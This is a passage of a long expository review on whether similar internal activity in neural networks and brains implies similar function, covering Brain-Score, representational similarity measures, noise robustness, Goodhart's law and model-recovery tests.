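Trained networks and brains often have activity that reflects the task, and Braun and colleagues asked what advantage could explain this. They considered good performance on new data, but proved that two-layer linear networks can achieve it without task-specific activity. Suppose every training input has the form (x, 0). The weights from the second input then never affect the hidden activity during training, but they determine how the network responds to (0, 1). Performance on inputs like (0, 1) therefore cannot be predicted from activity on the training inputs.

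Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't require task-specific activity either. Input noise passes through both layers, so its effect depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs each layer separately. In the two-unit example, add independent noise of variance σ² to each of the eight weights. The expected squared error, averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), is

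σ²(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + 4σ⁴

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. That sum is 2 for I and 3 for both Q and Q⁻¹. With σ = 0.1, the results are:

| Network | Cosine similarity of the hidden patterns | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ = W₂ = I | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0404 |
| W₁ = Q, W₂ = Q⁻¹ | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.0604 |

For this function, the error from weight noise is lowest only if W₁ is a rotation or reflection, which keeps the two hidden patterns at right angles and so brings their cosine similarity back to 0. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, among all solutions with the lowest training error, only those in the minimum representation-norm class minimise the expected error under weight noise.

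The digit classifiers that Braun and colleagues trained from eight random starts behaved in broadly the same way. The researchers also made altered versions with the same outputs, in which they rescaled units, duplicated units, or added units that did not affect the output. As weight noise increased, the altered versions lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the two copies of a unit partly averages out.

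This is a substantial positive result because it gives a condition under which networks that compute the same function must have the same similarity matrix. The condition also rules out many false matches, but networks that meet it can still have the same similarity matrix and compute different functions. In the row-swapping example, both networks already have the smallest possible weights, so they withstand weight noise equally well, and their hidden activity is identical. In the minimum representation-norm class, a matching similarity matrix means that the outputs are the same except for a possible rotation or reflection, and exchanging "true" and "false" is a reflection.

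Differences in activity can also affect what a network learns next, even if they don't affect its present behaviour. In *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?*, a conference keynote and tutorial, Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) compare three networks that do the same task with differently organised activity. They propose withholding part of the training data and then testing behaviour, which can reveal differences in how the networks transfer what they have learned.

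### Whether ordinary training supplies the pressure

Engineers don't usually add noise to a network's weights, and Braun and colleagues leave open how a network would arrive at any particular solution. Ordinary training may still have an effect similar to that of adding noise. Braun and colleagues' digit classifier started from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific activity. Many engineers also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the minimum weight-norm class.

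Another possible source is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights after each small random batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyse its effect on linear networks with any number of layers. They use an approximation in which SGD minimises

average error + η × average squared gradient

where η is the size of each training step and the gradient measures how steeply the error on one example changes with the weights. Most of the solutions with the lowest error have activity that doesn't match from one network to another. But the extra term selects solutions in which every layer of every network has the same activity, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently mixed versions of the inputs. In a two-layer network whose training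 labels are equally noisy in every output, the selected similarity matrix is, up to scale, that of the minimum representation-norm class. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which two six-layer linear networks, trained separately on randomly transformed digits, matched in every pair of layers.

The proof holds only if the network's remaining errors are unrelated to the input, and Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the match. Two of these are giving the networks data with different additional features and using weight decay. Weight decay breaks the match when two networks receive different versions of the inputs, because the minimum weight-norm class has a unique similarity matrix that depends on the inputs. With identical training data, weight decay should bring two-layer linear networks together. Ziyin and Chuang cite a CKA of about 0.2 for real networks, which are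 much further apart than the theory's ideal.

Evidence is mixed on whether recurrent networks, whose hidden activity feeds back into itself, reach similar solutions when trained on the same task. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of these networks on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes standard training as tending towards one typical solution per task. To find others, the researchers penalised each new network if its activity could linearly predict that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the tasks with activity that was organised differently and changed differently over time, so in both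 studies the task alone did not determine the activity.

*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) shows that a noisy network must favour activity patterns that the noise disturbs least, which can greatly reduce the number of good solutions. Brains have noisy cells and connections, so noise may well constrain their activity in a similar way. For this to help in comparing a model with a brain, noise must constrain both.

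These results also weaken one of Kieval's reasons for trusting RSA, that few mechanisms can perform a demanding task. Theiss and colleagues point out that engineers generally use larger networks for harder tasks, and each extra unit adds freedom to rearrange the activity. If networks trained on hard tasks still become alike, the way engineers train them must be part of the explanation.

### A proof that seems to contradict this

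Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity. The row-swapping example looks like a direct counterexample, since the activity is identical and the outputs are reversed. Whether it is one depends on their definitions. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer to a task, and Z₁ and Z₂ the hidden activity of two networks. The quantity I(A; B | C) measures how much B tells you about A if you already know C. The two networks are functionally similar for the task if

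I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

and representationally similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

In the first case, neither network's activity gives any information about the answer beyond what the other's gives. In the second, the same is true of the input. The second case implies the first because the input determines the correct answer. If Z₂ adds nothing about the input, it can add nothing about the answer.

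By these definitions, the networks with swapped rows are functionally similar, because a suitable readout could extract the correct answer from either one. Almudévar and Ortega state that perfect readouts must agree but actual readouts need not. Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean what the network actually outputs. Both results are therefore correct, and they conflict only because the papers define "function" differently. The distinction matters for honesty because two models might carry the same information about whether a statement is true, while one reports it and the other reports the opposite. Almudévar and Ortega's definition would count them as functionally similar.

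Their definition of representational similarity is also very broad. Any two networks qualify if each gives a different pattern for every input, because the pattern then identifies the input. The two systems that responded to a cat, a dog and a truck would qualify on those three pictures, although one tracked shape and the other brightness. Almudévar and Ortega recognise that this definition ignores how the activity is organised, so they add a version that allows only certain translations between the networks, such as linear ones. To score similarity under this version, they calculate the share of variation (R²) in each network's activity that the other's explains, and take the lower of the two values.

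Model stitching measures functional similarity by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained translator, then comparing the combined network's accuracy with that of the network that supplied the later layers. In a test of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also performed well, as one would expect if networks can share the information a task needs and differ in everything else.

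This experiment can't show that similar activity implies similar behaviour, because Almudévar and Ortega compared only networks trained to give the same answers on the same dataset. The sample therefore contained no pair like the one with swapped rows. The guarantee also applies only to a perfect match. An R² of 0.95 could leave out a feature that explains 5% of the activity, which was roughly the hard feature's share in the networks Lampinen and colleagues trained.

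Stitching can also succeed when two systems don't share a function. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith and colleagues (2025) stitched networks trained on different tasks and types of data into image classifiers, and did the same with clustered random noise. Successful stitching shows that a translator can turn one system's activity into something the other's later layers can use, but not that the first system uses its own activity in the same way.

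## Brain-Score and object recognition in the monkey brain

Researchers can write down every solution for a two-layer linear network, but they don't know exactly how a monkey's brain recognises objects. The best-known attempt to find out by matching a model's activity to the brain's focuses on the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Signals pass from V1, where cells respond to edges, through V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A simple classifier can identify the kind of object in view from the activity of many IT cells, even when the object's position, size or angle changes.

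### Networks that recognise objects better also predict the brain better

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of macaque monkeys while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-generated object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces. The object's position, size and angle varied widely, and it appeared against a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background gave no clue to the category.

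They then generated nearly 6,000 small networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the thresholds of the units. For each network they measured how accurately a classifier could read the category from its output layer, and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted each IT site's responses to new images. Among 2,016 networks with random settings, the two measures correlated at 0.55. Another 2,043 networks came from a search for settings that improved recognition, which didn't use the brain data. Among these the correlation was 0.78. No single setting correlated nearly as strongly with the fit to IT as recognition accuracy did.

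This suggested that a network that recognised objects even better would also fit the neural responses better. The researchers built a larger network by searching for combinations of designs that did well at recognising a separate set of objects. It matched people's accuracy on the eight categories, and its top layer predicted 48.5% of the variation in IT responses that was not due to noise, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below matched V4 best, predicting 51.7% of the equivalent variation there.

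IT cells respond partly by category, so any system that can identify the categories might predict their responses. To check, Yamins and colleagues scored a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT responses better than chance but much less well than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. Category information alone was therefore not enough to produce the network's match to IT.

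### How Brain-Score ranks a model

Brain-Score turned this kind of comparison into a public ranking that anyone can enter. When Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Brain-Score*, they stated the inference at issue, that the networks most functionally similar to the brain "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain".

The original version used 2,560 images like those in the 2014 study, with recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Each image appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. The response to an image was the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

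To score a network, the researchers show it the same images and record each layer's activity. A layer can have far more units than there are images, so they first reduce its activity to the 1,000 directions along which it varies most across a set of ImageNet photographs. For each recording site, they then use a form of regression that narrows these directions to 25 combinations and predicts the site's responses from them. The site's linear predictivity is the correlation between the predicted and real responses to held-out images. The score for a brain area is the median correlation over its sites, averaged over several ways of dividing the images.

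The ranking also includes behaviour. In an online experiment, 1,472 people saw images for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects each had shown. The researchers compare the network with people image by image, so it scores well only if it finds the same images difficult. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score. To allow for noise, they split the human data in half and estimate how well an ideal model could do:

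corrected score = r(model, people) / √r(one half of the data, other half)

If a network correlates with people at 0.4 and the two halves correlate at 0.64, the corrected score is 0.4/√0.64, or 0.5. In the 2018 version, the overall Brain-Score was the plain average of the V4, IT and behaviour scores. The platform now has dozens of datasets and covers language as well as vision, according to MIT Quest's page *Brain-Score*.

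The first ranking partly confirmed the 2014 result. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with Brain-Score at 0.92 among small networks, but Schrimpf and colleagues found no significant correlation among networks that were at least 70% accurate.

### Why a hard task might force a match

The best argument for inferring a shared mechanism from these results is the contravariance principle, which *Contravariance Theory* credits to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Kieval's defence of RSA relies on the same idea. A network can tell daytime photographs from night-time ones by their average brightness, the colour of the sky or the presence of street lamps. Few such shortcuts work if it has to name a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. Evolution and training may have arrived at similar solutions because few others would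 work.

The order of the layers supports this idea. Early network layers tend to fit early visual areas best, and later layers tend to fit later areas, although nobody trained the networks to match the brain. The whole sequence would be unlikely to match by accident.

*Contravariance Theory* also proves a version of the principle for artificial networks. Suppose that weighted sums translate perfectly between two ReLU networks, both at one layer and at the next. A ReLU unit's response bends where its input crosses zero, and a reversible weighted sum can't remove the bend. The translation can therefore hold on both sides of the ReLU step only if the units in the two networks bend at the same places, which means that individual units match. If the task forces a layer of d units to make real use of at least m of them, then

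share of units that match ≥ m/d

If a task needs 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units must have a counterpart in the other network. The paper also proves that if neither network has redundant units and the two match at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer, apart from rare exceptions.

Whether this applies to brains depends on how much redundancy they and the networks contain, which the paper leaves to future work. Theiss and colleagues point out that engineers use larger networks for harder tasks, which suggests there could be a lot of redundancy. *Contravariance Theory* answers that larger networks keep getting better at their tasks, so they are probably using many of the extra units. A more immediate problem is that the theorems require a perfect or nearly perfect linear match. The 2014 network left about half of the explainable variation in IT unexplained,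 and the theorems don't cover a match of that size.

### Backgrounds

Because the backgrounds in these images are random, a network can't use the scene to guess the category. But the network and the monkey's cells can still both respond to the scene, and Malhotra and Bowers tested how much this matters. They fitted the regression in the usual way, then tested four networks on 168 pairs of images, with each pair showing the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. When a network saw the same image as the monkey, the predictions were as good as usual. When it saw the other image in the pair, the share of variation it predicted fell by more than half.

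This shows that the score is not a pure measure of object recognition, but it doesn't show that the networks are poor models of IT. Suppose a cell's response is the sum of an object part and a background part, which vary independently and by the same amount. The squared correlation between prediction and response would then be:

| What the model tracks | Same background | Swapped background |
|---|---|---|
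| Object and background | 1 | 0.25 |
| Object only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Background only | 0.5 | 0 |

A perfect model of this cell loses three quarters of its score in the swap, because the cell itself responds to the background. More worryingly, in the middle column, a model that ignores the object scores exactly as well as one that recognises it. Malhotra and Bowers add that even the predictions that still hold after the swap could come from the object's texture instead of its shape.

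### The number of dimensions

A network's score may also depend on how many independent directions its activity varies in. One common measure of this is the effective dimensionality,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Four directions with equal variance give 4. Two directions with variances of 10 and 1, like the easy and hard features in an earlier example, give only 1.2. A weighted sum can build a response only out of directions that the network has, so a network with more of them offers the regression more to work with. Testing on held-out images limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

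A 2024 study by Elmoznino and Bonner linked high dimensionality to success in modelling the visual cortex. *Contravariance Theory* rejects dimensionality as an explanation for the match, because dimensionality would not account for the orderly pairing of layers with brain areas. That is a good reason to think that dimensionality isn't the full explanation, but a network that beats another by a few points may still do so because it has more features, rather than more brain-like ones. *Contravariance Theory* also acknowledges that untrained networks with good designs often predict brain responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones, so part of a score doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

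Training on object recognition may not be necessary for a good score either. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, researchers trained networks only to reproduce fMRI responses from several areas of the human visual system. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as leading networks trained on tasks.

### Psychological experiments and the replies

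In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argued that networks do badly on controlled psychology experiments, which change one feature at a time. Many other researchers published commentaries. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied to the commentaries and gave further examples in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*.

Baker and Elder tested configural shape, meaning how the parts of an object fit together, and concluded that "humans rely profoundly on configural cues, networks do not". The networks they tested included a CORnet model, from the family that supplied one of the top three models in the first Brain-Score ranking. Networks also fail to reproduce crowding, in which nearby objects make something harder to recognise, and filling in, the brain's way of covering gaps such as the eye's blind spot. Some networks do reproduce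 human errors about how glossy a surface is, and others share people's sensitivity to certain features of shape, a result that Bowers and colleagues were surprised to be able to replicate.

The commentators included several of the people who built Brain-Score. In Bowers and colleagues' account of the exchange, DiCarlo and six co-authors replied that the critics had no better model and that the field needs an open set of shared tests. They also planned to add Baker and Elder's experiment to Brain-Score, and said that some models came within the noise ceiling of the human data. If so, the failure is specific to the networks that Baker and Elder tested. Golan and 14 co-authors defended networks as the "current best" models because these can handle natural images. They argued that controlled experiments depend on the experimenter's theory and may miss what makes natural vision hard, so researchers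 should test models with both natural images and controlled experiments.

Others went further. Spratling thought that a model that can't process images isn't worth evaluating, and Love and Mok compared the critics' preferred models to toys. Tarr took the opposite view, arguing that strong claims that networks resemble people are mostly marketing and that readers should treat them as such.

Bowers and colleagues answer that they never proposed abandoning networks, and that simpler models which can't handle photographs have explained more about human vision. They also complain that DiCarlo and colleagues did not address their main objection, that a confound could produce the predictions. Judging from the exchange, this complaint is fair. A ranking compares only the models people have submitted, so the best available network could still match the brain because of a confound.

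The two sides' advice about experiments is easier to reconcile. *Contravariance Theory* recommends hard, natural tasks because they have fewer solutions, while Bowers and colleagues distrust natural images because they contain too many features to control. Researchers could train a network on a hard natural task and then test it on controlled images.

### How averaging affects the ranking

A good overall Brain-Score may be weak evidence that a network's activity resembles the brain's. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, found that behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variation in overall scores, and neural scores for only 33.33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the two kinds of score overlap.) The overall score weights them equally, but behavioural scores differ more from model to model, so they affect the ranking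 more. For example, a model that scores 0.40 on neural data and 0.60 on behaviour averages 0.50, and so ranks above one that scores 0.48 and 0.30, which averages 0.39. The two models at the top of the real ranking came 71st and 75th on neural scores alone.

Other ways of combining the scores are just as defensible. When Ahlert and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale before averaging, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.92. When they averaged each model's ranks across the tests, the correlation was only 0.47.

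Their more important finding is that correlations between neural and behavioural scores were low and sometimes negative. Across 80 models with a full set of 69 scores, the average correlation was 0.198. If similar activity were good evidence of similar behaviour, models with higher neural scores should also make errors that are more human-like. Measurement noise probably hides some of the relationship, as it did in Schultzberg's support-agent example, but these results give little support to the inference even in its weakest sense.

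### More capable networks that fit less well

Since 2018, networks have become much better at recognising objects without becoming better models of IT. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks' fit to IT on Brain-Score improved as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that accuracy, the fit declined. Fits to recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes showed the same rise and decline. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks, of which 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

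The researchers suspect that the newer networks rely on different features. In an online game, people marked the parts of each image that helped them recognise the object, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to resist images altered to fool it matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variation. Agreement fell sharply among more accurate networks, some of which used background textures.

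Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, compared more than 600 vision models on eight sets of brain recordings and found that the models' match to the recordings levels off with more training, so further progress in AI won't automatically produce better models of the brain. The number of recordings used to fit the regression had the largest effect on the match, which makes scores from studies with different amounts of brain data hard to compare.

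These findings count against the contravariance principle if higher accuracy means that a network has met a stricter demand. A defender could reply that the last few percentage points of ImageNet accuracy depend on distinctions that monkeys have no use for, so the network would be converging on the best way to do a different task. This reply is plausible, but it implies that a hard task supports the inference only if the brain evolved to do that task.

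### Goodhart's law and the navigation models

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Brain-Score invites this, because researchers use it to decide which models to keep. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a part F that comes from shared function and a part C that comes from everything else, such as backgrounds and extra dimensions. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves, then for a model that scores S points above average, the expected contribution of shared function is

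S × Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(C))

If F and C vary equally, 2 of the points for a model that scores 4 above average come from shared function. If researchers then copy the designs that work until the leading models differ little in F, C might vary three times as much as F, and only 1 of the 4 points would come from shared function. The score would then be a worse guide to which model is best, even if nobody had cheated or changed the calculation.

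In an early example from the 2014 study, Yamins and colleagues also searched directly for networks that predicted IT well. These networks predicted IT just as well as the best networks from the search for accurate recognition, but they were worse at recognising objects.

In the opinion piece *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that neuroscientists never settled what makes a model good, adopted the regression score as a substitute and then overfitted to it. In their opening example, from research on navigation, the models that best predicted the recordings were inconsistent with key properties of the circuit.

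For example, the brain's navigation system has grid cells, which fire whenever an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. A model whose units each fire at just one place has no grid cells, but a weighted sum of the units at the right places would reproduce a grid cell's activity very well. The regular spacing would come from the weights chosen by the regression, not from anything in the model.

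*Contravariance Theory*, which Yamins wrote with Aran Nayebi, takes a much more favourable view of this research. It lists Nayebi's 2021 models of the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, among the successes of training networks on tasks. It also suggests that searching for the right similarity score is "a bit moot", because on hard enough tasks a model that matches on a loose measure will also match on stricter ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that linear regression scores mainly reveal the tendencies of linear regression. Figures that *Contravariance Theory* cites from another study fall between these positions. Across a collection of models, regression scores correlated with RSA scores at 0.73 and with CKA scores at 0.67, so the choice of score still considerably affects which models look best.

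Brain-Score's developers try to address Goodhart's law by using many tests. Schrimpf et al. (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, expect faster progress if models have to satisfy more benchmarks at once. A model that matches one dataset by accident is less likely to match dozens. The platform also keeps much of its data private so that nobody can train models on it. These measures help against accidental matches that are specific to one dataset, but they help much less against a confound that most photographs share, such as the link between an object's shape and its texture. Averaging the test scores can also hide a failure on any one test.

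### What a high score supports

A high neural score on Brain-Score is good evidence that a network, together with its fitted weights, will predict how the recorded brain areas respond to new images of a similar kind. Earlier models of IT did this about half as well. When Yamins and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the object categories, it still captured much of the pattern of similarities in IT among images from the other half. Researchers have also used such models to design images that drive chosen cells, a stricter test that a later section describes.

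The predictions become less reliable as the images become less familiar. Bowers and colleagues cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam in which the match between networks and the human visual cortex was much weaker for unfamiliar objects. Researchers can reasonably trust a high-scoring model to predict how IT will respond to another photograph of a chair, but to learn whether the model recognises the chair by its shape, they need an experiment that separates shape from texture and background.

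Researchers also can't tell from the Brain-Score ranking how often a model whose mechanism differs from the brain's would still score well. They can estimate this by comparing models with a network they fully understand instead of with the brain.

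## Checking similarity scores against known answers

Researchers can check a similarity score by testing it on a system whose workings they already know. They treat the system as if it were a brain and use the score to compare it with several candidate models, one of which is correct. The more often the correct model scores highest, the stronger the evidence that a model with a high score against a real brain works like that brain. Statisticians call this procedure model recovery, and the recovery rate is the share of tests in which the correct model scores highest.

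### A known network in the brain's place

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) used six image-recognition networks with very different designs for its calibration test. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S adds recurrent (feedback) connections. ViT-B/32 uses attention, which lets each patch of the image draw on every other patch, and MLP-Mixer combines patches in another way. Each network was the target in turn, and all six designs were candidates each time. The candidate that shared the target's design was usually a separate copy, trained from different random starting weights.

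The conditions were much easier than in any brain experiment. The networks' activity contained no noise, the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, and the right design was always among the candidates. The researchers used 3,200 images of synthetic objects from the set that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT.

For every target, CKA was highest for the right design, although some wrong designs came close. Linear regression favoured the right design for most layers but a wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S, which is recurrent, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, so a neuroscientist who didn't know ResNet18's design would have wrongly concluded that it had recurrent connections. In a 2019 study cited by Han and colleagues, researchers used this kind of evidence about real brains, arguing for recurrent connections in the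 ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

A neuroscientist never has an exact copy of the brain among the candidate models, and usually has a more general question, such as whether the brain does something like convolution or attention. So Han and colleagues also excluded the target's own design from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 attention networks with three targets. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

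| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolution) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolution) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (attention) | 7 | 1 |

Scores also varied widely within each group, so a researcher who tested only one or two networks of each kind could easily have picked the wrong group. CKA's perfect record in the easier test is therefore weak evidence of how it performs when every candidate is wrong in some respect.

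Similarity scores distinguished right designs from wrong ones better with photographs and synthetic objects than with the pictures of textures and noise that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, even in the networks' early layers. The number of images may explain some of that difference, since there were only 135 texture and noise pictures and at least 3,000 of every other type.

Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet's regression scores against the monkey brain are about as high as its scores against another AlexNet. So even if the monkey's visual system were an AlexNet, AlexNet would score about the same as it does now.

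### Recovering a model from human judgements

Noise makes recovery harder, and Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how much harder with simulated human behaviour. They started from a large experiment in which people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. A vision model can make the same choice from its internal activity. For images a, b and c,

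P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

where S is the similarity between two images' activity patterns and T sets how random the choices are. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, both have a similarity of 0 to a truck, and T is 1, the model chooses the truck 79% of the time.

Before comparing models, researchers usually fit each one to the data. They multiply the model's activity by a matrix of weights, chosen to stretch, shrink and mix its features so that it agrees with people as well as possible. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 models this way to 4.5 million human judgements. People's answers matched the majority view 67.8% of the time, and Avitan and Golan then set T so that each model's choices were equally variable.

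Next, they took each fitted model in turn and used it to generate new judgements, as if it were the human population. All 20 models, including the one that had produced the data, then started again from their original activity and were free to adjust to these judgements. The winner was the model that best predicted judgements about new images. With 600 simulations for each amount of data, the recovery rates were:

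| Simulated judgements used for fitting | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Below 20% |
| 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | Below 80% |

Guessing would give 5%, so the method does better than chance. But few laboratories will ever collect 4.2 million judgements. Even with that many, Avitan and Golan could not reliably identify broader properties of the model. They identified the type of training correctly in 73.7% of simulations, and whether the network used convolution or attention in 70.3%.

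The main reason seems to be that fitting makes the models more alike. Every model's pattern of similarities moved towards the human one, and the models that moved furthest were the hardest to recover. Models whose fitted activity varied in many independent directions were also hard to recover. Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced each model's activity to its own 500 main directions of variation, so differences in the number of fitted weights were not the cause.

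The errors also favoured particular models. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly won on data that other models had generated, which makes its wins weaker evidence that it is the right model. Suppose 20 models are equally likely to be right, and one of them always wins on its own data but also wins 10% of the time on data from each of the other 19. When it wins, the chance that it is right is 1/(1 + 1.9), or 34%. A model that wins only 60% of the time on its own data, but never on data from other models, is certainly right when it wins. A single recovery rate for the whole set of models doesn't show this difference.

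Less flexible fitting improved recovery, but the models then predicted human judgements less well. Avitan and Golan call this a trade-off between accuracy and identifiability. A researcher who chooses the fitting method with the highest scores will therefore choose the one that is worst at telling models apart. On the real human data, the most flexible fit brought several models close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen to make their predictions differ, which should help more than collecting more judgements.

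These figures apply to one task and one set of models. Brain recordings contain many continuous measurements per image instead of a single choice, so recovery could be better or worse with them. Avitan and Golan point out that good recovery is necessary but not sufficient, since in a real experiment the true system isn't among the candidates.

### One brain as the standard for another

For real brains, we know only part of the right answer. Two healthy monkeys presumably recognise objects in much the same way, so a sensible score should count their brains as a match. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) build a standard on this idea in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Alan Turing proposed that people should be unable to tell a machine's behaviour from a human's. Feather and colleagues add that the machine's internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more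 than one brain's activity differs from another's.

To run the test, a researcher chooses a distance measure and calculates the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Researchers can use any distance measure, and each one defines a different test.

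By this standard, some models do better than the usual noise ceilings suggest. Feather and colleagues report that models of monkey IT cortex, human responses to natural images, and mouse visual cortex reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals. They conclude that researchers need new benchmarks for these areas more than slightly better scores. The best models of monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, however, fall far below the agreement between animals.

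Failing to find a difference in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none. With three animals, a symmetric measure gives three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals. Even if all three of the model's distances are larger than those between animals, the standard rank-sum test gives p = 0.1, which most researchers would not call significant. In such an experiment, a bad model can therefore fail only the requirement that its distances not be systematically larger.

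Comparing brains with brains shows how well true matches score, but it doesn't show how often false matches occur, no matter how many animals are added. If the measure is loose enough, all brains will match each other, and many models that work differently will match them too.

#### Translating between animals

Comparing different brain areas can provide known mismatches from real brains. A good method should match V1 in one mouse with V1 in another, but not with a higher visual area. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, use this test to decide how much flexibility a comparison should allow. They look for the strictest set of translations that still maps activity between animals as accurately as possible, and propose using the same set between models and brains.

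To measure how well a method separates areas, let a be the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different animals, and b the average dissimilarity between recordings of different areas. The specificity is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Some invented figures show why a method can be too strict as well as too flexible:

| Translation | Same area (a) | Different areas (b) | Specificity |
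|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| About right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Too flexible | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The strict method fails because it doesn't recognise that two recordings come from the same area.

Thobani and colleagues began with artificial networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A weighted sum translated poorly between the outputs of the same layer in two networks, but it worked well on the units' summed inputs, before the nonlinear activation function converted them to outputs. The researchers therefore built a translation that reverses the activation function, applies a weighted sum, and then reapplies the function. It predicted activity almost as well as a far more flexible method and had higher specificity than the other methods they tried. A version of it also worked well on recordings from 31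 mice. In human fMRI data, ordinary linear regression worked best, perhaps because each voxel combines the activity of many cells.

They also recommend predicting the model from the brain, because ordinary linear predictivity only measures how well the model predicts the brain. If one of a model's two units carries the same signal as a brain area and the other carries something unrelated, the model predicts the brain area perfectly, but the brain area predicts only one of the units. When Thobani and colleagues predicted models from human brain data, they could distinguish models that had looked equally good at predicting the brain. The best-scoring model was a network whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of tissue. Earlier work had already favoured it because its layout resembles that of the visual cortex.

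Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between accurate prediction and specificity. The two studies tested different abilities, which may explain why this appears to contradict Avitan and Golan. Thobani and colleagues mainly tested whether a method can tell one layer or brain area from another, while Avitan and Golan tested whether it can tell the right model from its rivals. The first task is probably easier because, after fitting, 20 good vision models differ less from one another than areas at different stages of vision do. When Thobani and colleagues did compare four rival models of the mouse brain, stricter methods separated them better when predicting the brain from the models, but worse when predicting the models from the brain. Wider separation also doesn't show that the right model scored highest. Predicting a model from a brain is further limited, as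 Thobani and colleagues acknowledge, because an experiment records only some of the brain's cells, so even a perfect model could contain units that the recorded cells can't predict.

### When the ceiling is too low

A claim that a model scores as high as the noise in the data allows depends on an accurate estimate of that limit, called the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the common estimation methods on simulated recordings with a known ceiling. Several methods underestimated it, especially when the repeated recordings came from different people.

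One common method correlates each person's response with the average response of everyone else. The trouble is that the same brain signals may be present in everyone but mixed in different proportions in each person's voxels. With many people, the estimate approaches

true ceiling × cos θ

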